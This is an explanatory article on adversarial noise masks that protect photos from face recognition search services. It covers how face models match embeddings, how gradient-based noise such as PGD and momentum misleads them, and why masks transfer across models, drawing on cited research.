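# Adversarial noise masks that protect photos from face recognition, compared with dataset poisoning

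## How face recognition matches photos and how noise misleads it

An adversarial noise mask is a faint, computed change to a photo's pixels that causes face recognition software to misidentify the person in it. A person can add one before posting a photo, and the photo should still look much the same to people. Dataset poisoning uses similar noise to corrupt the collection of photos that the software learns from or searches.

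For example, a user (the person who wants protection) posts a holiday photo on a social network. The operator of a face search service already holds two clean photos of the user (photos without protective noise): a portrait from an employer's website and a picture from a local newspaper. Both appeared next to the user's name. Someone uploads a copy of the holiday photo to the service to find out who it shows.

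Services of this kind scrape their photos, copying images in bulk from public web pages. Anyone can use PimEyes, which compares an uploaded photo with stored measurements of billions of faces and returns links to similar ones within seconds, according to Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*. A German subscriber pays €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. The EU has banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping since February 2025. Köver thinks the ban very probably covers PimEyes, but the service is still online. Clearview AI sells a similar search to government agencies, and its collection keeps growing. Its number of facial images is given as more than 50 billion in a US immigration enforcement contract of September 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*), more than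 60 billion in a US border agency contract of February 2026 (FedScoop, *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*), and more than 70 billion in an undated company profile (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI*). The number of people in these images is not given. Clearview is also testing an unreleased tool that starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's addresses, employers and social media accounts, according to Lacsina, citing WIRED, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

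### From photo to name

*Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides face recognition into four steps: finding the face, cropping and aligning it, computing an embedding, and comparing that embedding with others.

A detector first scans the holiday photo and outputs a box around each face, often with the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The software then crops the photo to the box, rotates and scales the face to put its features in standard positions, and shrinks the result to a fixed size. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) uses 112 by 112 pixels, which makes 37,632 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Cropping removes the beach and the other people, along with any noise that the user added to them. Noise on the face has to survive the resizing to affect recognition.

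The third step turns these pixel values into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers. FaceNet, a model that Google published in 2015, produces 128 of them. An embedding model has to place photos of one person close together and photos of different people far apart, and it can do this for faces that were not in its training data. An operator could instead train a classifier with one output for each known person, but Cilloni and colleagues point out that every new person would then require a new network.

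FaceNet acquires this ability through a training rule called the triplet loss. Each training example consists of three photos: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person, and a negative n of somebody else. If f(a) is the embedding of photo a, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the loss is

L(a, p, n) = max(‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + m, 0).

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin m. Until then, training adjusts the network to move the two photos of the same person closer together and the stranger's photo farther away.

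In the last step, the software measures distances between embeddings and uses them for verification, identification or clustering. Verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. The software reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. Identification means finding out who a person is. The software searches a database of named reference photos for those nearest to a query photo of an unknown person. (Papers usually call the query photo a probe image and the reference photos gallery images.) Clustering groups photos whose embeddings lie close together, so that each group probably shows one person. It doesn't require names, but a single named photo can then reveal who is in the rest of its group, so leaving a holiday photo untagged offers little protection.

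The operator chooses the threshold. A low threshold produces few false matches but misses more true ones. Cilloni and colleagues give 1.242 as FaceNet's threshold and 4 as the largest possible distance between two of its embeddings. Both figures are probably squared distances, because FaceNet scales every embedding to length one, and two embeddings of that length can be at most 2 apart. The threshold would then be about 1.11 in ordinary distance.

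Suppose, for example, that embeddings had two numbers instead of 128 and that the threshold were 1.0. The holiday photo has the embedding (0.2, 0.3). In the database, the user's portrait has (0.5, 0.7), the newspaper picture has (0.2, 0.9), and a photo of a stranger has (1.4, −0.6). The distance from the holiday photo to the portrait is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The newspaper picture is 0.6 away, and the stranger's photo is 1.5 away. The portrait is the nearest neighbour and its distance is below the threshold, so the service links the holiday photo to the user's name.

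### How noise moves an embedding

To break the link, the user has to move the holiday photo's embedding without visibly changing the photo. Random noise does this badly because its effects on the embedding largely cancel out. Adversarial noise is calculated to have a particular effect, and an input that contains it is called an adversarial example.

The calculation relies on working out how much a neural network's output would change if a pixel value in the photo or one of the network's internal numbers, called weights, changed slightly. Engineers use this information during training to adjust the weights. An adversarial attack uses it to adjust the photo instead, leaving the weights unchanged.

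Let x be the holiday photo as a list of pixel values and r one of the user's reference photos. The squared distance between them is

D(x) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖²,

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇D(x) = 2 J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(r)).

J(x) is a table with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that embedding number changes with that pixel value. The gradient combines these rates into one number per pixel value. If that number is positive, slightly raising the pixel value increases the distance to the reference photo, and if it is negative, slightly lowering the pixel value does.

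The simplest attack takes one step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x)).

The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. It keeps only the sign because, for small changes, the distance grows by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value. If no value may change by more than ε, that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction given by its gradient entry's sign. Suppose the average gradient entry had a size of only 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and ε were 8/255. The change to one pixel value would be too small to notice and would add about 0.00003 to the squared distance. But all 37,632 changes increase the distance, so together they would add about 1.2,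 enough to change the outcome of many comparisons.

The user can also run a targeted attack, which moves the photo's embedding closer to another person's. In that case, D is the distance to a photo of that person, and the step subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it. A targeted attack also works for a user who has no other photo of themselves to use as r. If they used the clean version of the same photo, both the distance and the gradient of D would be zero at the start, so the method would have no direction to follow. Adding a little random noise at the start also solves this problem.

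One large step is a blunt instrument, because the gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to the photo where the user computed it. Repeating the calculation with smaller steps works better. If δ is the noise so far, starting from zero, each round computes

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇D(x + δ)), −ε, ε),

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts any value outside the range back to its nearest end. A further clip keeps the finished photo within the valid range of brightness. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and most of the masks in the literature are variations on it. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, use a limit of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and ten rounds for FaceCloak, their mask. A pixel value of 120 out of 255 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 128 after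 four rounds and stays there. If the sign flips, the remaining rounds can bring it back.

Repeating the step makes the noise considerably more effective. Yahn and colleagues reproduce results from earlier work for a verification test in which the noise had to make each face match another, randomly chosen identity. The single step succeeded in 28.1% of cases on average across four face models, and PGD in 45.5%. In tests of FaceCloak, average protection across six models rose from 37.9% with two rounds to 75.0% with ten, then levelled off. Part of the early rise comes from the larger amount of noise, since two steps of 2/255 cannot reach the limit of 8/255.

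### Noise budgets

The noise budget ε limits how much each colour value can change. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to about 3% of the full range. This limit is easy to enforce and to compare across papers, but it is a crude guide to what people notice, because the same amount of noise is more visible on a smooth cheek than in hair. FaceCloak has a nominal budget of 8/255 but allows changes of up to 32/255 in finely textured areas, where noise is harder to see, and around the eyes, nose and mouth, where Yahn and colleagues expect it to disrupt recognition most.

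Other budgets use measures designed to reflect visible difference directly. DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) is derived from SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and a DSSIM of 0. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network trained on everyday photographs and measures the distance between their internal features, so again a lower score means a smaller difference. Either measure can serve as a hard cap or as a penalty. Cilloni and colleagues cap DSSIM, while Cherepanova and colleagues subtract a multiple of LPIPS from the distance they are trying to increase, so a more visible change is worthwhile only if it moves the embedding far enough to offset the penalty.

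The measures do not always agree. In a comparison by Yahn and colleagues, an older method called TIP-IM is less visible than FaceCloak by SSIM (0.92 against 0.81) but more visible by LPIPS (0.18 against 0.13). A claim that one mask is less visible than another therefore means little without the name of the measure, and none of these scores replaces asking people to look at the photos.

### What counts as protection

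The table uses the two-number example to show how far, and in which direction, the embedding must move. It lists places where a mask might put the holiday photo, with the threshold still at 1.0.

| Holiday photo | Embedding | Distance to portrait | Distance to newspaper picture | Distance to stranger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 | User named |
| Weak mask | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | User named |
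| Mask against the portrait only | (−0.6, 0.9) | 1.12 | 0.80 | 2.50 | User named |
| Mask away from everyone | (−0.6, −0.3) | 1.49 | 1.44 | 2.02 | No match, but user is still nearest |
| Mask towards the stranger | (1.0, −0.3) | 1.12 | 1.44 | 0.50 | Stranger named |

Two reference photos are harder to escape than one. In the third row, the mask defeats the comparison with the portrait, but the newspaper picture still matches. Cilloni and colleagues warn that a program that tries to escape several reference photos in turn can get stuck in a loop, because the noise that helps against one may cancel the noise that helps against another.

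In the fourth row, the mask pushes the distance past the threshold, so a verification system would report that the photos show different people. A face search service that shows the closest faces regardless of distance would still rank the user first. To prevent identification, the masked photo must be closer to some photo of another person than to any photo of the user in the database, which is the formal goal Yahn and colleagues adopt.

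Researchers summarise such tests as a protection rate, the share of tests in which the system fails to name the right person. Yahn and colleagues take one query photo at a time, put the other photos of the same person into a database with thousands of photos of other people, and rank them all by distance from the query. Top-1 protection succeeds if the nearest photo shows somebody else, and the stricter top-5 protection succeeds if none of the five nearest shows the user. In one set of FaceCloak's results, the average is 85.4% for top-1 and 79.3% for top-5. The top-5 figure is closer to real use because people rarely stop at the first face in search results. Cherepanova and colleagues note that police departments often compile a list of suspects, so they also count the 50 nearest photos.

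A protection rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because face recognition sometimes fails on unmasked photos. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested Amazon's Rekognition on clean photos, its best match was right 93.7% of the time. By the definition above, that is a protection rate of 6.3% without a mask.

### Known and unknown models

All of the formulas so far contain the face model f, so the user needs a copy of that model, including its weights, to compute the gradient. Researchers call this the white-box setting. It is convenient for experiments but unrealistic for the holiday photo, because commercial operators keep their models private. In the black-box setting, the user does not know the operator's model (the target model) and computes the mask on a different one (the surrogate model). Suitable surrogates are easy to find, since many good face models are open source. Cilloni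 and colleagues assume a black-box setting in which the user has full access to one or more plausible models but does not know which model the operator runs.

The mask then protects the user only if it transfers, meaning that noise computed on the surrogate also misleads the target. Noise often transfers because models trained for the same task rely on partly similar features, but success against one model is weak evidence of success against another. In the verification test that Yahn and colleagues reproduce, the single-step attack succeeded in 53.0% of cases against MobileFace and in 1.4% against FaceNet.

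The user also has to decide which photos to alter. An upload mask adds noise to the query photo so that it fails to match clean reference photos. Poisoning, the approach of schemes such as Fawkes and LowKey, adds noise to the photos that the operator will store as references or use for training, so that later clean photos fail to match.

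## Why noise made against one face recognition model works on others

A mask transfers when the operator's model reacts to it in much the same way as the surrogate. This can happen even though separately trained models have different weights and often different designs. One explanation is that models trained for similar tasks rely on the same faint patterns in the pixels. If they do, their gradients should point partly in the same direction, and the angle between the gradients determines how much of a mask's effect carries over. Research on face models has also found that their embeddings arrange people in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation. Most of the evidence on faint patterns and gradients comes from classifiers of objects and handwritten digits, so it applies to face recognition only by analogy.

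### Shared brittle features

Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that helps tell classes apart. Some patterns, such as the shape of a cat's ears, are visible to people and survive small changes to the pixels. Others are too faint for people to see, and a little noise can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these faint patterns non-robust features.

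Here, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning f tends to be higher for the +1 class than for the −1 class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker adds the worst possible noise within the budget to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but its average does not stay positive under such noise.

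On this account, adversarial noise works by reversing non-robust features. Because these features come from the data, two models trained on similar data are likely to use many of the same ones, and noise that reverses them will affect both.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They gave every training photo a wrong label by a fixed rule, so that all cats, for example, got the same one. They then added faint noise that made an already trained network assign each photo to its wrong class. To a person, every photo in the resulting set looks mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of ordinary test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Learning from the visible features would have led to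 wrong answers, so the network must have learned from patterns in the noise. With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy was 63.3%, although a small part of that may come from visible features that correlate with the labels.

A further experiment by Ilyas and colleagues links these features to transfer. They made the mislabelled set with noise computed on a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, and trained five designs on it. They also measured how often noise from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of the same five designs. The noise more often fooled the designs that learned more from the mislabelled set. This is expected if transfer depends on shared features, but five designs are a small sample, and some other property of a design could affect both results.

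Ilyas and colleagues also cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial noise that does not transfer. A network trained on images with that noise did not learn to classify ordinary images. The result fits their explanation of transfer, but it also means some adversarial noise depends on quirks of a single model. A mask may contain both kinds, and only the part that uses shared features will help against the operator.

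The same reasoning should also apply to faces, since training a face model rewards any pattern that separates one person from another. But Ilyas and colleagues tested only photos of objects and animals, and their classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes instead of comparing embeddings, as face recognition models do.

### How much of the effect carries over

If two models use the same features, a change that raises one model's loss should tend to raise the other's. The loss is the number the noise has to increase. For a classifier, it measures how wrong the answer is. For a face model, it can be the squared distance D between the photo and a reference photo of the user.

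Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived how much of the increase to expect. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean photo, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss at the same photo. For small changes, the most effective noise of length e against the surrogate points along its gradient:

δ = e · g_s / ‖g_s‖.

The target's loss then changes by approximately

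δ · g_t = e · (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = e · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A user with a copy of the target model could follow g_t itself, which would raise the loss by e · ‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer.

Suppose the noise has length 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4, and the cosine is 0.3. White-box noise would raise the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, while noise from the surrogate would raise it by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. To get the full 2.0, the user would need noise 3.3 times as long, which may be visible. If the cosine were zero, the noise would have no effect, and if it were negative, the mask would make the user easier to recognise.

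A cosine of 0.3 between the two models' gradients is far above chance, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a face crop with 37,632 pixel values, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√37,632, or 0.005, in magnitude.

Most masks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the total length of the noise. With the fast gradient sign method, the effect on the target depends on whether the two models' gradients have the same sign at each pixel value. Each change raises the target's loss where the signs agree and lowers it where they disagree, in proportion to the size of the target's gradient there. If the signs agree on 65% of the target's gradient, weighted by size, the mask has 65% − 35% = 30% of the white-box effect.

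In the earlier example with a budget of 8/255, white-box noise added about 1.2 to the squared distance. At 30%, transferred noise adds about 0.35. A clean photo at a distance of 0.5 from the user's portrait has a squared distance of 0.25, and the threshold of 1.0 is still 1.0 when squared. The white-box mask raises the squared distance to about 1.4, which breaks the match. The transferred mask raises it only to 0.60, so the photo still matches.

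Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, training each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, noise from the surrogate was more similar to noise computed directly on the target, and the target's error rate came closer to the white-box rate. Both correlations were statistically significant, and a second test on Android malware gave the same result. The user can't apply this check to a private system, because it requires the target's gradient.

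The cosine between two deep networks' gradients can be quite small. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average of 0.141 on CIFAR-10 between ResNet18 and VGG16, which have different designs. Chance would give about 0.018 for images of that size. Yet noise made against ordinary ResNet18 models with a budget of 8/255 fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time. The noise is probably so much stronger than it needs to be against the model it was made on that a fraction of that strength is often enough to fool another. The formula is also only a rough guide at this budget, since it assumes that neither gradient changes between the clean photo and the masked one.

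### Why some surrogates work better than others

Gradient alignment can't fully explain transfer, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model serves as the surrogate, but transfer often works better in one direction. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that noise computed on ResNet50 fooled VGG16 in 74.8% of cases on CIFAR-10, while noise computed on VGG16 fooled ResNet50 in 43.2%.

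One reason for such differences is the length of the target's gradient, which appears in the formula. A target with small gradients is hard to fool with any noise. Demontis and colleagues also point to the surrogate's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data in detail. Engineers can reduce it through regularisation, such as penalising large weights during training.

The loss of a complex model has many small peaks whose positions depend on the training images. An attack can stop at one of these peaks even though the target model has no peak there. A simpler model has a smoother loss, and noise that raises it is more likely to raise the loss of other models too. In the digit experiment, the simpler version of each type of classifier was the better surrogate on average, even when Demontis and colleagues trained it on only a fifth of the surrogate data. However, fooling a simple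 model takes larger noise, which is more visible.

For poisoning, by contrast, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target. Demontis and colleagues repeated the poisoning test on photos of six well-known people, training small classifiers to distinguish one of them from the other five, but found no clear difference between simple and complex surrogates. This was their only test on faces, and the poisoning was meant to make a classifier less accurate overall, whereas Fawkes tries to hide one person.

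Zhang and colleagues show that a simple, smooth surrogate isn't always better. They studied adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial noise to the training images to make a model harder to fool. Models trained with a little of this noise are better surrogates than ordinary ones, but models trained with a lot of it are worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity (the cosine defined above).

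Smoothness here depends on how fast the gradient can change as the pixels change. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has length 4 and can change by up to 20 per unit of noise. Over noise of length 0.5, it can change by 10, more than its own length, so the direction computed at the clean photo may be useless at the masked one. If the gradient can change by only 2 per unit, it changes by at most 1 over the same distance and still points in roughly the original direction.

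Adversarial training with a small noise budget makes a model much smoother while barely reducing gradient similarity. A larger budget adds little more smoothness but reduces the similarity further. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happens because the altered training images no longer resemble those the target model learned from. Other alterations had a similar effect, including CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes their labels. At its strongest setting, CutMix lowered the success rate of noise made against ResNet18 and used on VGG16 from 71.4% to 15.7%. Strong alterations of this kind also produced the smallest gaps between training and test performance, so a model that handles new images well can still be a poor surrogate.

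Across the surrogates in the CIFAR-10 tests, smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the target and the noise budget. Gradient similarity mattered most for faint noise. Against VGG16, its correlation with transfer success fell from 0.92 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The attack's success rate on the surrogate itself had almost no correlation with transfer success, partly because the attack worked well on nearly all surrogates.

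These results partly conflict with the advice to prefer simple surrogates. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with a direct penalty on large pixel gradients and models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. The penalty produced smoother models, but sharpness-aware minimisation produced better surrogates in 23 of 24 comparisons. On ImageNette, a set of larger photos in ten classes, the gradient penalty produced better surrogates in 21 of 24. Combining sharpness-aware minimisation with a related penalty on how strongly the network's outputs react to pixel changes worked better than ordinary training on both sets. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised the average cosine with VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.219 and the success rate at 8/255 from 71.4% to 96.6%.

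### Face embeddings that match after a rotation

Face models offer another way to compare what networks have learned, because their embeddings are meant for measuring distances. Embeddings from separately trained models can appear unrelated. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, cite Bhatta and colleagues, who trained the same face model design several times and found that one model's embedding of a photo couldn't be used to find the same person among another model's embeddings. Bhatta and colleagues saw this as a security advantage, since an operator whose database leaked could train a new model and make the stolen embeddings useless.

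Two face models' embeddings may be incompatible only because their coordinates differ. Two maps of a city look different if one has north at the top and the other has east, but the distances between buildings are the same. Similarly, training a face model shapes the distances between people's embeddings but leaves the orientation of the whole arrangement to chance. If orientation is the only difference, a single rotation should make the two models' embeddings match.

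In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested this on ten face models. The models differed in design and training method, had from about 6 million to 45 million weights, and were trained on 500,000 to 17 million images. McNeely-White and colleagues passed 11,856 photos through each pair of models and calculated the map that brought one model's embeddings closest to the other's. They then ran verification on different photos and video frames from the same benchmark, comparing embeddings from one model with embeddings from the other.

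At a setting that wrongly accepts 1% of pairs showing different people, the original models correctly accepted 96% of matching pairs on average. Comparisons across models reached 95% with a general linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, and 91% with a rotation alone. For many pairs of models, a rotation found from 256 photos worked almost as well as one found from the full set.

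One of the most accurate models mapped badly onto three of the weaker ones. Its training had compared each face with only a random tenth of the other identities at a time, and a nearly identical model trained with all the identities did not have this problem. Matching also got worse at stricter settings, especially between strong and weak models.

Rubab and colleagues used a stricter design, fitting each map on photos of 70% of the people and testing it on the other 30%. They compared four face recognition models (ArcFace, AdaFace, MagFace and KPRPE) and ten general image models not trained specifically to recognise faces. They subtracted each model's average embedding before fitting a map. They then took query embeddings from one model and searched for the same person among embeddings from the other.

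The table gives their results on LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a collection of 13,233 news photos of 5,749 people. Their rotations could include a mirror reflection, which also preserves distances. The last column gives the share of pairs showing the same person that the system accepts after a rotation, when it is set to wrongly accept 1% of pairs showing different people.

| Models | Top-1 match, no map | Top-1 match, rotation | Top-1 match, linear map | Verification, rotation |
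|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 0.20% | 99.62% | 99.62% | 96.73% |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | 0.25% | 98.84% | 98.85% | 97.09% |
| KPRPE to MagFace | 0.23% | 98.76% | 98.80% | 96.60% |
| CLIP to ALIGN | 0.17% | 87.16% | 87.44% | 53.64% |
| Florence-2 to Kosmos-2 | 0.21% | 58.19% | 94.16% | 11.86% |
| SAM to InternVL3 | 0.68% | 6.66% | 46.18% | 4.66% |

Without a map, matching is close to chance, which agrees with Bhatta and colleagues. After a rotation, matching is almost perfect for the three pairs of face models. Results for the general models vary widely and are worst for SAM, which Meta trained to outline objects in images.

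The top-1 figures may overstate how well the method works. Rubab and colleagues' search formula does not exclude the query photo from the database, so some hits may be the other model's embedding of the same photo. Many people in LFW also have only one photo, so the search could hardly find them unless the query photo was in the database. Verification probably better measures how well the method matches different photos of a person. For ArcFace and AdaFace, it reaches 96.73% on LFW but only 68.41% on CFP, a collection of posed celebrity photos.

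The maps between face models carried over to new data. A rotation from ArcFace to AdaFace, fitted on CFP, gave 99.03% top-1 matching on LFW. But for the general models, average top-1 matching fell from 72.68% on CFP to 39.21% when Rubab and colleagues applied the CFP maps to LFW.

Rubab and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could identify the open-source model closest to a private system. This would help a user choose a surrogate, but the comparisons require embeddings from the private system, which face search services rarely reveal.

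### From matching embeddings to transfer

A user who masks a holiday photo doesn't need to know the rotation between the surrogate's embeddings and the target's, because the operator compares embeddings from a single model, and a rotation doesn't change the distances between them. If the two models differed only by this rotation, even on masked photos, a mask that moved the holiday photo away from the user's portrait in the surrogate would move it just as far from the portrait in the target.

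Real models match only approximately. Let f_a(x) be the surrogate's embedding of a photo x and f_b(x) the target's. If R is the best rotation, then

f_b(x) = R f_a(x) + r(x),

where r(x) is the remainder that the rotation fails to explain. Let x be the clean photo and x′ the masked one. Subtracting the equation for x from the equation for x′ gives

f_b(x′) − f_b(x) = R (f_a(x′) − f_a(x)) + (r(x′) − r(x)).

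The left side is the shift that the mask causes in the target. The first term on the right is the shift in the surrogate, turned by R but unchanged in length. The second is the change in the remainder. In the worst case, these two terms point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so

shift in target ≥ shift in surrogate − ‖r(x′) − r(x)‖.

Only the change in r matters. A constant remainder, such as a fixed difference between the two models' average embeddings, drops out.

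Suppose a mask shifts the surrogate's embedding by 0.9. If the remainder changes by 0.2, the target's embedding must shift by at least 0.7. If the remainder changes by 0.8, the guaranteed shift is only 0.1, which is too small to rely on. The actual shift could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.7, depending on the direction of that change.

A large shift doesn't guarantee protection either, since the embedding could move towards another photo of the user. But the same argument works for the distance between the masked photo and any reference photo, which can differ between the two models by at most the difference between the remainders of the two photos. For example, one mask in the earlier table moved the holiday photo towards a stranger. In the surrogate, the masked photo was 0.50 from the stranger and 1.12 from the user's portrait, a gap of 0.62. Even if the stranger is farther away in the target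 and the portrait is nearer, the stranger is certain to be closer than the portrait as long as each distance changes by less than 0.31.

The guarantee is weaker for models that match only after a general linear map. Such a map can shrink some directions, so the shift in the surrogate has to be multiplied by the map's smallest stretching factor before subtracting the change in r. This matters for Florence-2 and Kosmos-2, for example, because a linear map matches them far better than a rotation does.

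The bound is useful only if r changes little when the user adds the mask, and the matching experiments can't establish that. They show only that r is small enough on clean photos for the models to recognise the same people. McNeely-White and colleagues didn't test masked photos, and neither did Rubab and colleagues, who leave adversarial attacks to future work.

For example, suppose a photo had only two pixel values, p and q, and q were 0 in every clean photo. If the surrogate computes p + 10q and the target computes p, the two models agree on all clean photos. But the surrogate's gradient is (1, 10) and the target's is (1, 0), so the cosine between them is about 0.10. Noise of length 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient shifts the surrogate's output by about 1.0 but the target's by only about 0.01, because the change in the remainder cancels almost the entire effect.

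Something similar could happen with real faces. Rubab and colleagues think a linear map works because photos of faces occupy a small, fairly simple region of all possible images, and different models represent that region in similar ways. Adversarial noise can move a photo out of that region. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers long believed all adversarial examples lie outside the region of natural images, though more recent work has found some inside it. A user also chooses the mask for its strong effect on the surrogate, so the search tends to pick up the surrogate's quirks, which are what r contains.

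In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider the ideal case of two networks that always give the same output, although their internal representations differ by an invertible linear map. They prove that any noise added to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks' outputs. The proof requires the outputs to agree on every possible input, including noisy ones, and tests on clean photos don't check this.

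Gupta and colleagues also prove that noise added directly to a network's internal representation generally does not transfer to other networks. If the representations contain 512 numbers and differ by a random rotation, the average size of the transferred effect is about 3.5% of the original, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. A mask avoids this problem because it changes pixels, which each network converts into its own representation. In an experiment with ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting point, noise added to the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the original ones, while noise added to deeper layers mostly failed on the new networks. This setting is favourable to pixel noise, since an operator's model may differ from the surrogate in both design and training data.

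Wang and colleagues demonstrate the opposite extreme. They used the gradients of two networks to search for noise that raises the loss of one while keeping the loss of the other low. On CIFAR-10, their noise still fooled ResNet50 in 99.55% of cases, almost the same as before, but its success rate against VGG16 fell from 74.78% to 1.24%. A user has no reason to want such a mask, but plenty of noise evidently fools one model and leaves another almost unaffected, and an ordinary attack on a single surrogate does nothing to avoid it. Results for face models can be uneven too, as in the earlier verification test, where single-step noise worked far better against MobileFace than against FaceNet.

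## How masks are made to transfer to unknown systems, and how well they do

Noise computed on one surrogate often exploits quirks that the operator's model doesn't share. To reduce this problem, researchers vary the surrogate or the photo during the computation, so that the noise has to work under many conditions. They can also make each step of the computation depend on earlier ones. These techniques greatly improve transfer in experiments, but success still depends heavily on the target model.

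### Several surrogates at once

In an ensemble attack, the user computes one mask against several face models together. With surrogates f₁ to f_K, the mask increases a weighted sum of the distances in all of them:

D_ens(x + δ) = Σₖ wₖ ‖fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(r)‖².

Here x is the clean photo, δ the noise, r a reference photo of the user, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the models' gradients. The models' contributions therefore add up for changes that help against all the surrogates, while a quirk of one model contributes only a fraction of the total.

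We can roughly estimate the gain from using several surrogates by assuming that each model's gradient has a part that all the models share and a random part of its own. Averaging K gradients keeps the shared part and shrinks the random part by a factor of √K. If the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.14, as for ResNet18 and VGG16 in the earlier CIFAR-10 test, four surrogates raise the cosine with the target to 0.23. Adding more can't raise it above about 0.37, because the target's gradient has a random part too. Real ensembles may gain less, since models trained on the same photos can share quirks that the target lacks.

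*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways to combine image classifiers and found that averaging their raw class scores worked better than averaging their probabilities or losses. This doesn't carry over directly to face models that output embeddings instead of class scores. Averaging the embeddings wouldn't make sense, because the coordinates of separately trained models differ by a rotation. Rotation doesn't change the distances between embeddings within each model, so the user can add those up instead.

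LowKey, by Cherepanova and colleagues, gives four models equal weight and measures the masked photo's distance from the clean version. It also includes the distance for a slightly blurred copy of the masked photo, which favours smoother noise that doesn't depend on fine pixel detail.

### Momentum

Ordinary PGD takes each step using only the latest gradient. The search can therefore follow small bumps in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have. Momentum keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the step from that:

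g ← μ g + ∇D(x + δ) / ‖∇D(x + δ)‖₁

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).

The total starts at zero. The norm ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, and dividing by it stops a single round with a large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next round. At μ = 0 the method is ordinary PGD, and at μ = 1 every past round counts fully.

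Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one pixel value in four rounds are 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2. PGD raises the value twice, lowers it once and raises it again. With momentum at μ = 1, the running totals are 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, so the value rises every round. Momentum thus keeps a brief reversal, which may come from a quirk of the surrogate, from changing the direction.

Dong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. They computed noise on one classifier, Inception v3, and tried it on a related one, Inception v4. A single step fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases, repeated steps in 22.8%, and repeated steps with momentum in 48.8%. On Inception v3 itself, the rates were 72.3%, 100% and 100%. Repetition without momentum therefore made the noise stronger against Inception v3 but worse at transferring. The noise made with momentum fooled three classifiers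 with defensive training in only 7.8% to 15.2% of cases.

### Random changes to the photo and the surrogate

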